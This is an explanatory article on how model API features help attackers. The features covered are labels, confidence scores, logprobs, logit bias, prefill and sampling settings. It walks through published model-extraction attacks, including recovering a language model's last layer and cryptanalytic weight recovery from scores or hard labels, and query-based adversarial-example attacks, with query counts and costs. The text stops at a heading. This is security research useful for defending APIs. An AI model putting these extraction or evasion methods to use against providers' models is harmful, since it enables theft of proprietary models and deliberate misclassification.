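# Model API outputs and controls as attacker capabilities: labels, scores, log-probabilities, logit bias, prefill and sampling settings

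## What can a caller of a model API see and set?

A model API (application programming interface) lets a company sell the use of a machine-learning model while keeping the model on its own computers. A customer's program sends a request, or query, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. Before opening the API, the provider decides how much of the model's output to return (the returned detail) and which parts of the computation the customer may adjust (the caller controls). The answer may be a single word, or it may include the numbers from which the word came.

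Developers have good uses for both. A spam filter that returns a score is more useful than one that returns only yes or no, and a programmer who can forbid a model certain words can keep its output in a required format. Attackers can use the same features. Using only API answers, researchers have trained working copies of other people's models and determined whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, computed the entire last layer of two language models sold by OpenAI, for under $20 in queries. Their attack used only two documented API features that developers were using for ordinary work.

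### From raw scores to an answer

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam. A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Both finish with one raw score for each possible output, and that raw score is a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

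pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where zᵢ is the logit of output i and n is the number of possible outputs.

Suppose a toy language model has a vocabulary of four tokens: *hot*, *cold*, *weak* and *gone*. Given the text "The tea is", it produces the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, respectively. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Dividing each exponential by the total gives probabilities of about 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

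The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to logits of 2, 1, 0 and -1 gives 7, 6, 5 and 4, but the probabilities stay the same because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.718 times as likely as the other, whatever else is in the vocabulary.

If the four outputs were classes, a classifier would pick *hot*, the class with the highest probability. An answer that contains only that class is a hard label, and 0.644 is the class's confidence score. A language model normally draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so *hot* comes out in about 64 of 100 draws and *gone* in about 3. The provider's software adds the drawn token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 runs, each with its own logits and probabilities.

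A real language model computes its logits with a matrix multiplication. Carlini and colleagues write the whole computation as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the text so far and g is everything in the model except its last layer. The output of g is the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden dimension. The last layer, the projection matrix W, turns those h numbers into one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA models have a hidden dimension between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

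### What comes back

A provider can cut the computation off at several points and send the caller whatever is there. For the toy model, with "The tea is" as the text, the choices look like this:

| Returned detail | What the caller sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text or hard label | *hot* | How close the other tokens came |
| Top score | *hot*, 0.644 | How the other 0.356 divides |
| Top-2 logprobs | *hot* −0.440, *cold* −1.440 | How the last 0.119 divides between *weak* and *gone* |
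| All logprobs | −0.440, −1.440, −2.440, −3.440 | One number common to all the logits |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0, −1 | The internal state and the weights |

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. Programmers like logprobs because they can add them to get the logprob of a whole reply, whereas multiplying the tokens' probabilities soon gives a tiny number. Top-k logprobs are the logprobs of the k most likely tokens.

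Top-k output reveals a much smaller share of the distribution when the vocabulary is large than it does in the toy example. With k = 3, the caller could work out the fourth probability too, since all four add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a top-5 API omits 99,995 probabilities at each position. For a 200-token reply, the caller sees 1,000 of 20 million probabilities.

The step from all logprobs to logits is much smaller. Each logprob is the logit minus the logarithm of the total, which in the toy case is ln 11.475, or 2.440. Someone who has every logprob knows the exact differences between the logits and lacks only that logarithm, which is one number per prompt. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, they knew of no production API that returned complete logits, and the APIs they studied returned top-k logprobs.

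Providers can also round the scores they return, or send several replies to the same prompt. OpenAI's API used to have an option, echo, that returned the caller's prompt along with the reply. Until OpenAI ended the combination in 2023, callers could use echo with logprobs to see the log-probability the model assigned to each token of a text they had written.

### What the caller can set

Prefill, the first control to act, is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's reply and the model then continues. If the prompt asks how the tea is, the caller can start the reply with "Careful, the tea is". Like an ordinary prompt, prefill changes the model's input, but it takes the place of words the model would have written. This changes the model's internal state and therefore all four logits. *Hot* presumably becomes more likely, but the only way to find the new values is to run the model.

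Logit bias is a number that the caller adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI's help page on the setting describes a list of token IDs, each with a value from −100 to 100. A bias of −100 blocks the token in most cases. In OpenAI's example, a model given "Once upon a" would almost certainly continue with "time". With both tokens for "time" blocked (with and without a leading space), it continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary".

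Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against all other tokens combined by exp(b). OpenAI gives the example of a recipe site that wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 was often too weak, 5 worked, and 10 produced the word too often. These biases multiply the odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000. In the toy model, a bias of 4 on *gone* raises its logit from −1 to 3, which makes the least likely token the most likely.

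The sampling controls determine how the software draws the next token. The software divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and favours the most likely token, and one above 1 narrows them. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, and the language model behaves like a classifier that returns a hard label. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, *hot* and *cold* add up to only 0.881, so top-p keeps *weak* as well.

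| Setting | *hot* | *cold* | *weak* | *gone* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Logit bias of 4 on *gone* | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |

Top-k sampling is easy to confuse with top-k logprobs. Top-k sampling limits which tokens the software may draw, while the k in top-k logprobs sets how many tokens' log-probabilities the caller can see at each position. An API can offer either without the other.

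In the APIs that Carlini and colleagues describe, the provider applies the caller's bias before it computes the logprobs it reports. A caller who biases *gone* to the top therefore sees a logprob for it, which a top-2 response would otherwise have left out.

### The attacker as a customer

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Model Inference API Access* describes an adversary who gets in "via legitimate access to the inference API", which means with an account and a payment method. Requiring a login does not keep this adversary from using logprobs or logit bias, because the provider sells those features to every account holder.

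What the attacker can learn then depends on the interface. Carlini and colleagues assume that a caller who sends a text learns only from the API's answer, not from response times or other side channels. Under that assumption, the provider's design of the API determines how much each query reveals. The attacker chooses which queries to send and how many to pay for, so researchers measure an attack by the queries, tokens or dollars it uses. Adding a feature to the API can make each query reveal more, or let the attacker compute something that no number of queries would have revealed before. Security researchers therefore list API features among an attacker's capabilities, alongside others such as control over training data.

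An attacker may query a model for several purposes. Model extraction means using queries to recover a model's parameters or a working copy of its behaviour. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes an adversary who collects a model's answers and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and an attacker can attempt it even if the API returns only hard labels or plain text.

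Many people use a model only through a product, such as a shop's chatbot, where they see text and can set nothing, but an attacker may be able to learn more about the same model through an API. MITRE points out that many applications rely on the same models and share their weaknesses, so an adversary can look for a weakness through the API and then attack the applications. The interface that matters most for security is therefore the one that exposes the most outputs and controls to anybody who buys access.

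Someone who holds a model's weights can compute the logits for any prompt on their own hardware, with no bill per query, no rate limit and no provider keeping logs. They can also read the model's internal state, calculate exactly how the output responds to small changes in the input, and alter the model. An API caller would get none of this directly, even if the API returned complete logits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists query access and model control as separate capabilities. Model control there includes both openly published weights and fine-tuning APIs, which let a customer train a provider's model further, so a provider can sell a limited form of model control without releasing the weights.

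Classifying attackers by their knowledge of the system is too coarse for API features, because two attackers who know equally little about a model's internals can receive different outputs from its API. Security writers often use this classification, calling attackers white-box if they know everything about the system and black-box if they know little or nothing. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attempts to fool a classifier into score-based attacks, which use confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, which need only the final labels.

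### Comparing interfaces

A workable rule for comparing what APIs give an attacker is that one API is at least as strong as another if a caller can compute the second's answers from the first's.

The rule ranks outputs from most to least detailed, starting with the four logits. A caller who has the logits can subtract 2.440 from each to get all the logprobs, then delete the lower two to get the top-2 logprobs. Deleting one more and undoing the logarithm leaves *hot* with its probability of 0.644, and dropping the number leaves only the text. (If the provider's software drew the token at random, the caller can make the same kind of draw from the full probabilities.) Exact scores rank above rounded ones because anyone can round them. The weights rank above all these outputs because their holder can produce any of them.

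A caller can't calculate a more detailed output from a less detailed one. Suppose a second model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.644, 0.300, 0.040 and 0.016. A top-score API returns *hot*, 0.644 for both models, so no calculation on those answers can tell the models apart.

That argument applies to single answers, and repeated queries can weaken it. If an API returns only text, sampled at temperature 1, a caller can estimate the probability of *hot* by sending the same prompt 1,000 times and counting. *Hot* will appear about 644 times, and the estimate will usually be within three percentage points of the true probability. At temperature 0, all 1,000 queries return *hot*, so the caller learns nothing after the first. How much a caller can learn from text alone therefore depends on the temperature.

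Caller controls have no rung of their own. A logit bias, for example, returns nothing itself but changes which answer the API returns. Suppose an API returns only text, at temperature 0, and accepts a logit bias. The first query returns *hot*. If the caller blocks *hot*, the second returns *cold*. If the caller blocks both, the third returns *weak*, so the only remaining token, *gone*, must rank last. The caller now has the complete ranking of the vocabulary from three hard labels. An API with top-2 logprobs and no controls would never reveal that ranking, however often the caller repeated the prompt. Using graded biases instead of blocking, Carlini and colleagues recovered the logits themselves, up to the common offset, without seeing any logprobs. With enough queries, a caller can therefore compute more from text plus logit bias than from top-2 logprobs alone, even though text alone is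 two rungs lower.

Adding an optional control never makes an API less useful to an attacker, who can leave it unset. How much the control helps depends on what the API returns and how many queries the attacker can make. Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could also leak logits. Prefill lets the attacker choose the exact point in a reply at which to read whatever the API returns. A provider therefore has to judge its features in combination, because one that looks harmless alone may make another reveal more.

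### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE put it

NIST's taxonomy comes closest to this division between what a caller can see and set. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues write that query access varies with the "degree of generation control" (such as temperature and logit bias) and the "richness of the returned generation" (such as log-probabilities and several replies to one prompt). For classifiers and other predictive models, they define query access as submitting queries and receiving labels or confidences, and don't mention controls. They list limits on both settings and output as a way to weaken some attacks, but warn that such limits may interfere with beneficial uses.

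MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers outputs more fully than settings. It describes levels of access that range from full knowledge of a model's internals to use of a public API or a product built on the model. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers class scores that appear in logs or API responses even though the system doesn't need them to function and nobody meant the end user to have them. According to MITRE's *Invert AI Model*, an attacker can use such scores, for example, to reconstruct private training data.

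OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers model extraction in its 2025 list for applications built on large language models. The entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, is about excessive use of resources, and it tells developers to "restrict or obfuscate the exposure of logit_bias and logprobs in API responses". This wording is muddled, because logprobs appear in responses but logit_bias is a setting in the caller's request. A developer who followed it literally could remove the logprobs but leave an API that returns only text and still accepts a bias. That is one of the interfaces from which Carlini and colleagues recovered logits, in a paper that OWASP lists among its references.

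## How much do confidence scores help someone copy a classifier?

Logistic regression is a good place to see what a score is worth, because a caller can copy the whole model with school algebra. This common two-class classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. The sum, w·x + b, is the model's logit, and the confidence score is

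p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

A caller who receives p can compute the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + b. Each score therefore gives the caller one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries determine them exactly, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a bank sells access to a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The model uses two features, income and existing debt, both in hundreds of thousands of dollars. Its weights are 1.2 for income and −0.8 for debt, and its bias is −0.5. The caller knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

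| Income | Debt | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | b = −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6682 | 0.7 | w₁ + b = 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2142 | −1.3 | w₂ + b = −1.3 |

Subtraction gives w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = −0.8. The caller can now compute any applicant's score without paying the bank again. Copying the model takes three queries, no matter how many loans the bank used to train it.

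### What hard labels leave out

If the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse", the caller can still find the boundary by binary search. The answer changes where w·x + b crosses zero, which is where the score would be 0.5. With no debt, the model refuses an income of 0 and approves an income of 1. It then approves 0.5 and refuses 0.25 and 0.375. Each query halves the remaining range, so after 20 queries the caller knows to within about one millionth that the answer switches at 0.416667, an income of $41,667. A second search, with debt fixed at 1, finds the switch at 1.083333. Two points determine a straight line, so after about 40 queries the caller can predict how the model will label everyone.

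However many hard labels a caller collects, they can learn the parameters only up to a positive multiplier. Weights of 1.2 and −0.8 with a bias of −0.5 produce the same decision line as weights of 12 and −8 with a bias of −5, so the two models give every applicant the same label. But for an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, the first model's score is 0.668 and the second's is 0.999. The multiplier acts like a language model's temperature setting, in that it changes the scores but never the winning label. Someone with their own records of repaid loans could choose a plausible multiplier but could not check it against the API.

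### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) started the argument over scores in commercial APIs. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML let customers upload data, train a model and query it online. All four returned precise confidence scores along with the labels. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

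Amazon's service used logistic regression. One model recognised handwritten digits from 64 features. With ten classes it had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and the researchers copied it with 650 queries, for seven cents. A model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and 15 cents, partly because Amazon sorted numeric features into bins and the researchers had to find the bin edges first. Both copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested.

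BigML's paying customers queried decision trees, which have no such formula to invert. A decision tree puts an input through a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds $40,000, until it reaches an end point with a fixed label and score. Two end points that both mean "approve" usually have different scores, so a caller who varies one feature at a time can see when the input has moved to another end point and work out the question that separates the two. BigML also accepted queries with features missing and answered from the point in the tree where it needed the missing feature. This let the attackers map the tree from the top down and reduced the number of queries needed to copy a credit-risk tree from 1,722 to 1,150.

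Tramèr and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, dropping the scores, in local experiments on several kinds of model. To copy two-class logistic regression models, they used an older boundary search much like the one above. For the other models, they trained a copy on the returned labels.

| Model copied | Average queries with scores | Average queries with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 2,050 |
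| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 (same label on all tested inputs) | 26,000 (over 99.9% the same) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9% the same) | 108,200 (about 99.2% the same) |

Hard labels made copying 20 to 100 times as expensive, and the neural network copies were also slightly worse. That gives less protection when copying is cheap to begin with. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the most expensive entry in the table comes to $10.82. An attacker who accepted a less exact copy could spend even less. For two-class logistic regression, 827 well-chosen queries gave a copy that matched over 99% of labels. The models were tiny, though. The neural networks had about 1,100 parameters on average, and the researchers doubted that attacking them through hard labels would be any cheaper than using the API honestly.

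### Rounding the scores

A provider can also keep the scores but round them. If the bank rounds to two decimals, its three answers become 0.38, 0.67 and 0.21, from which the caller calculates weights of 1.20 and −0.84 and a bias of −0.49. These are close to the true values, and more queries would bring them closer. The caller has to avoid inputs that produce extreme scores, because a score of 0.9997 rounds to 1.00, which has infinite log-odds.

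For logistic regression with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. (BigML already rounded to five, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits.) Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attack can't distinguish end points whose scores round to the same number. Rounding to three or four decimals badly damaged the attack on most of the trees that predicted a class, though two stayed just as easy to copy until scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding had no effect on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the end point.

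### A copy that works and a copy that matches

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two meanings of "copy" that have been mixed together so far. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the bank's model mistakenly refuses a group of reliable borrowers, an accurate copy approves them and a faithful copy refuses them. A thief who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original's weaknesses on their own computer needs fidelity. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

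Accuracy is the easier goal, and scores matter less for it than one might expect. Jagielski and colleagues simulated an attack on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They sent it about 130,000 photographs, a tenth of the public ImageNet collection, and trained a smaller model on the answers. The right class was among the copy's five best guesses 84.8% of the time, against 83.5% for the same model trained on ImageNet's own labels. When the classifier returned only its top five scores instead of all 1,000, the copy did no worse, at 85.0%. They did not test the classifier's hard labels alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from having a better labeller.

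Fidelity is harder to reach by training. In a test on small pictures of clothing, the attacker had the victim's exact training data and method, but the copy agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images and about 60% of random inputs. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs produce different functions. Agreement can be higher (a copy of a classifier for house numbers reached 97.6%), but an attacker who wants the exact function has to calculate the weights instead of training new ones.

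Even complete logits don't guarantee that someone can copy a classifier. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks give identical outputs on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs, so a caller could need an exponential number of queries to find the difference. An efficient method can therefore work only if its target isn't one of these networks.

### Calculating a network's weights from precise scores

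The calculation depends on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most popular building block of classifier networks at the time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is a linear function. When one switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, leaving a kink.

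Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 0.5 · max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At x = (1, 1) the first neuron's sum is exactly zero. When the neuron switches on there, the output's slope changes by 3 × 2 = 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 × (−1) = −3 in the x₂ direction. The second neuron is active on both sides, so it doesn't affect these changes. The attacker divides −3 by 6 and finds that the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.5. Since the sum is zero at (1, 1), the bias on that scale must be −0.5. The true weights are twice as large, but the copy can still produce the same output because rescaling the next layer's weight compensates for any positive factor.

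*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) turns this idea into a full attack, borrowing from methods for attacking ciphers. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space, looks for kinks, and measures the slope on both sides of each one. This gives the weights of every first-layer neuron except for their sign, because a kink looks the same whichever side the neuron is active on. The attacker finds the signs with further queries. They can then calculate the first layer's output for any input, and they repeat the procedure on the next layer until only a linear layer is left.

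The method recovered a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input. A deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. For deeper networks in general, the computation needed to work out the signs grew exponentially with layer size. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to avoid this exponential growth and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

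These neural networks are larger than any that Tramèr and colleagues copied, but the conditions are also much friendlier to the attacker. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker:

- knows the number and size of the layers
- can submit any numbers at all as input
- sees the raw output, which the model computes with 64-bit precision
- faces a network with a single output that uses only ReLUs

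Some of these conditions may soon be unnecessary. Two papers from September 2026, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, drop the requirement that the attacker know the layers. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented work on other non-linear activations at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

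Of these conditions, precision is the one an API provider controls most directly. The attacker measures slopes by comparing outputs at nearly identical inputs, and coarse rounding erases the difference. Jagielski and colleagues say that altering the returned probabilities, or withholding some of them, breaks their early version of the attack. Rounding therefore looked like a good defence against exact copying of neural networks, though it is a poor one for logistic regression. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja have since challenged that view in a paper, cited by *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), whose title describes output rounding as "not a free defense".

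### Exact copies from hard labels

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that, at least in theory, recovers a ReLU network from labels alone. Until then, the accepted view was that returning only hard labels was even safer, because a label has no slope for an attacker to measure. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov list it among the measures that would easily break their own attack.

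The method starts like the search for the bank's boundary. The network is linear wherever no neuron switches, so its boundary there is flat, and the attacker can find points on it by binary search and work out its direction. The boundary changes direction where a neuron switches, because the network becomes a different linear function. The attacker can solve for the weights of all the neurons by comparing enough of these flat pieces. As with the bank, the result is the original function times an unknown positive constant.

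The number of computing steps the attack needs grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for a network with n neurons and k hidden layers. Four neurons in one layer take about 8 million steps, which a computer can finish quickly, but ten take about 2¹¹⁴, which no computer could finish. Chen and colleagues report copying networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on a single processor core. The formula implies that those networks had very few neurons, each with many inputs. The attack still requires known layers, arbitrary inputs and 64-bit arithmetic, and it handles only two classes.

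Within weeks, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* that extraction no longer needed exponential time. They report extracting an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. If they were right about the running time, returning only hard labels instead of precise outputs would no longer deter a well-resourced attacker, however large the network.

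Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this. They argue that a neuron that is active for almost every input leaves hardly any bends in the boundary for an attacker to find. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it makes the copy noticeably wrong. The attacker could keep looking for an input that switches it off, but the search becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. This seems a strong objection to the claim that the attack is always fast, but a weaker one to the claim that it often works.

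Work from August and September 2026 has improved parts of the method:

- *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a way to recover the neurons' signs from hard labels without trying exponentially many combinations. This solves a different problem from the one about neurons that rarely switch.
- *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the step that groups boundary points by neuron. It includes tests on LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. For a network with 3,072 inputs the experiment was only partly black-box, and the running time is an estimate that relies on access to the weights.
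- *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) carries the attack through from start to finish on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agree with the originals on over 98% of outputs.

The largest network in the last of these papers has 96 hidden neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report 832, and the classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked through its raw outputs had 2,048.

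### Does removing the scores prevent copying?

If the scores are removed, an attacker can't recover them, however much money they spend. This is true of both the two-feature loan model and a deep network. It may not matter, since attackers often want only a classifier that gives the right labels, but it does matter if they need the original's exact confidence in each answer.

The other attacks still work without scores, but they become harder by very different amounts. Copying a logistic regression model goes from costing cents to costing at most a few dollars, which won't stop anyone with a reason to copy it. Researchers have made exact copies of neural networks with up to 832 neurons using hard labels, compared with 2,048 using raw outputs. The first such attack on hard labels dates only from 2024, so that gap may not last. Removing scores also does little to stop an attacker who submits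 many ordinary photographs and trains a model on the answers, because that attacker mainly needs the labels.

None of the methods for calculating a whole network's weights carries over to a large language model. They need to change an input by a millionth and observe the output, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by such small amounts. They also need a network built from linear pieces, and a language model's attention layers contain smooth functions such as softmax. Providers run these models with far less than 64-bit precision and often keep the architecture secret. The models are also much larger. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its digit classifier, and at that rate a model with 7 billion parameters would take some 200 billion queries, even without the other obstacles. A language model's last layer is an exception, because it is purely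 linear and API callers can access its outputs. Distillation avoids the problem altogether by training on the model's text.

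## How much do confidence scores help someone fool a classifier or expose its training data?

Besides copying a classifier, an attacker may want to make it mislabel a particular input or to learn something about the records in its training data. Hard labels alone are enough for both attacks, but scores can greatly reduce the effort required, in one test by a factor of about 230.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Most of the research uses photographs and limits how much the attacker can change each colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific one, which is much harder. Query counts are comparable only if the size limit, type of attack (targeted or untargeted) and success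 rate are similar.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Someone who holds the weights can calculate the gradient, which is the list of slopes that shows how a score responds to each number in the input. A caller who sees only scores can estimate each slope by finite differences:

slope ≈ (f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)) / 2δ

Here f is the score and δ is a small change to one number in the input x. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident that a photograph shows a cat. The caller raises the red value of one pixel by 0.001 and gets a score of 0.79998, then lowers it to 0.001 below its original value and gets 0.80002. The slope is −0.00004 / 0.002 = −0.02, so more red in that pixel makes "cat" slightly less likely. With hard labels, both queries would return "cat" and the caller would learn nothing about the slope.

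Estimating the gradient for one number in the input takes two queries. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, avoided most of this cost by changing all the numbers at once. They add a random noise pattern u to the whole image, subtract the same pattern from a second copy, and compare the target class's score on the two. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the attacker should move the image towards the pattern, and otherwise away from it. Averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

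g ≈ (1 / 2nδ) · Σ (f(x + δuᵢ) − f(x − δuᵢ)) · uᵢ

The attack uses about 50 queries for each estimate. That is too few to measure how each of the 268,203 colour values affects the chosen label's score, so the estimate only weakly matches the direction that would raise the score fastest. After each estimate, the attacker moves every colour value a small fixed amount in the estimated direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process. A couple of hundred of these steps are usually enough to produce the chosen label.

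### The same classifier with less output

Ilyas and colleagues then tested attacks on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, while giving the attacker less and less detail from its output. Each attack had to make the classifier return a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any colour value by more than 0.05. The last column shows the cost of the queries at $2.40 per 1,000, the price that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at the time for one of its own classifiers.

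| Returned detail | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

This comparison is about as fair as any in the literature, since the network, the size limit and the task stay the same. The success rates differ slightly, though, and the last row comes from 100 images instead of 1,000.

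Removing all but the top score made the attack about four times as expensive. The attacker's difficulty is that the target class, say "dog", doesn't appear in the answer for a photograph of skiers. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a photograph of a dog and gradually blend in the skiers. Between blending steps they use the estimated gradient to raise the "dog" score again, so that the label never drops out of the answer. They used this method on Google's Cloud Vision API, which returned a list of labels of varying length with scores that weren't even probabilities. The result still looked like skiers, and Google's classifier labelled it a dog with a score of 91%. (They allowed changes of up to 0.1 there, so this doesn't belong in the table.)

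Removing the last score multiplied the number of queries by another 54. To replace the score, the attacker adds slight random noise to the current image 50 times and counts how often the label stays "dog". If 45 of the 50 noisy copies keep the label, the image is further inside the "dog" region than if 30 do. The attacker uses this count as a rough score and otherwise continues as before. Each score now takes 50 queries instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold increase. The 2.7 million figure therefore applies to an attack that imitates scores with labels, and one designed for labels from the start might need far fewer queries.

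### Attacks designed for hard labels

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) described a method of this kind at about the same time, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original photograph. At each step the attacker tries a random sideways move, then a small move closer, and keeps the new image only if its label is still wrong.

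On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the walk took an average of 1.2 million queries to settle. The final changes to the images were about as small as those from attacks that use the true gradient. But most of the queries were used for the last refinements. In one targeted example, the image looked to people like just a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

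*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failed moves that the Boundary Attack discards. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, like the search for the bank's cut-off income. Around that point, roughly half of all small random changes keep the wrong label and half lose it. Adding up the changes that keep it and subtracting those that lose it gives a direction leading away from the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues make the same calculation, but with the difference in scores instead of +1 or −1. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches for the boundary again on the way back to the original photograph, and repeats.

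Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report the size of the change after a fixed number of queries. These are the medians for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, on the same scale as the 0.05 limit:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.615 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.596 | 0.219 |
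| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.091 |

If any wrong label will do, HopSkipJump, which sees only labels, needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to get the change to half the images under the 0.05 limit. That costs at most $12 at Clarifai's price. When the attacker wanted a specific label, the median change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, so fewer than half the images were within the limit. Ilyas and colleagues, using all the scores, had succeeded on half of their images after 11,550 queries. The comparison is rough because the two papers attacked different networks, but scores clearly still saved queries. How much of the 230-fold gap remained is unknown, because Chen, Jordan and Wainwright stopped their HopSkipJump tests at 25,000 queries per image.

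Google's vision API allowed 1,800 requests a minute when the paper was written. At that rate, 11,550 queries would take under seven minutes and 2.7 million would take 25 hours.

### Help from another model

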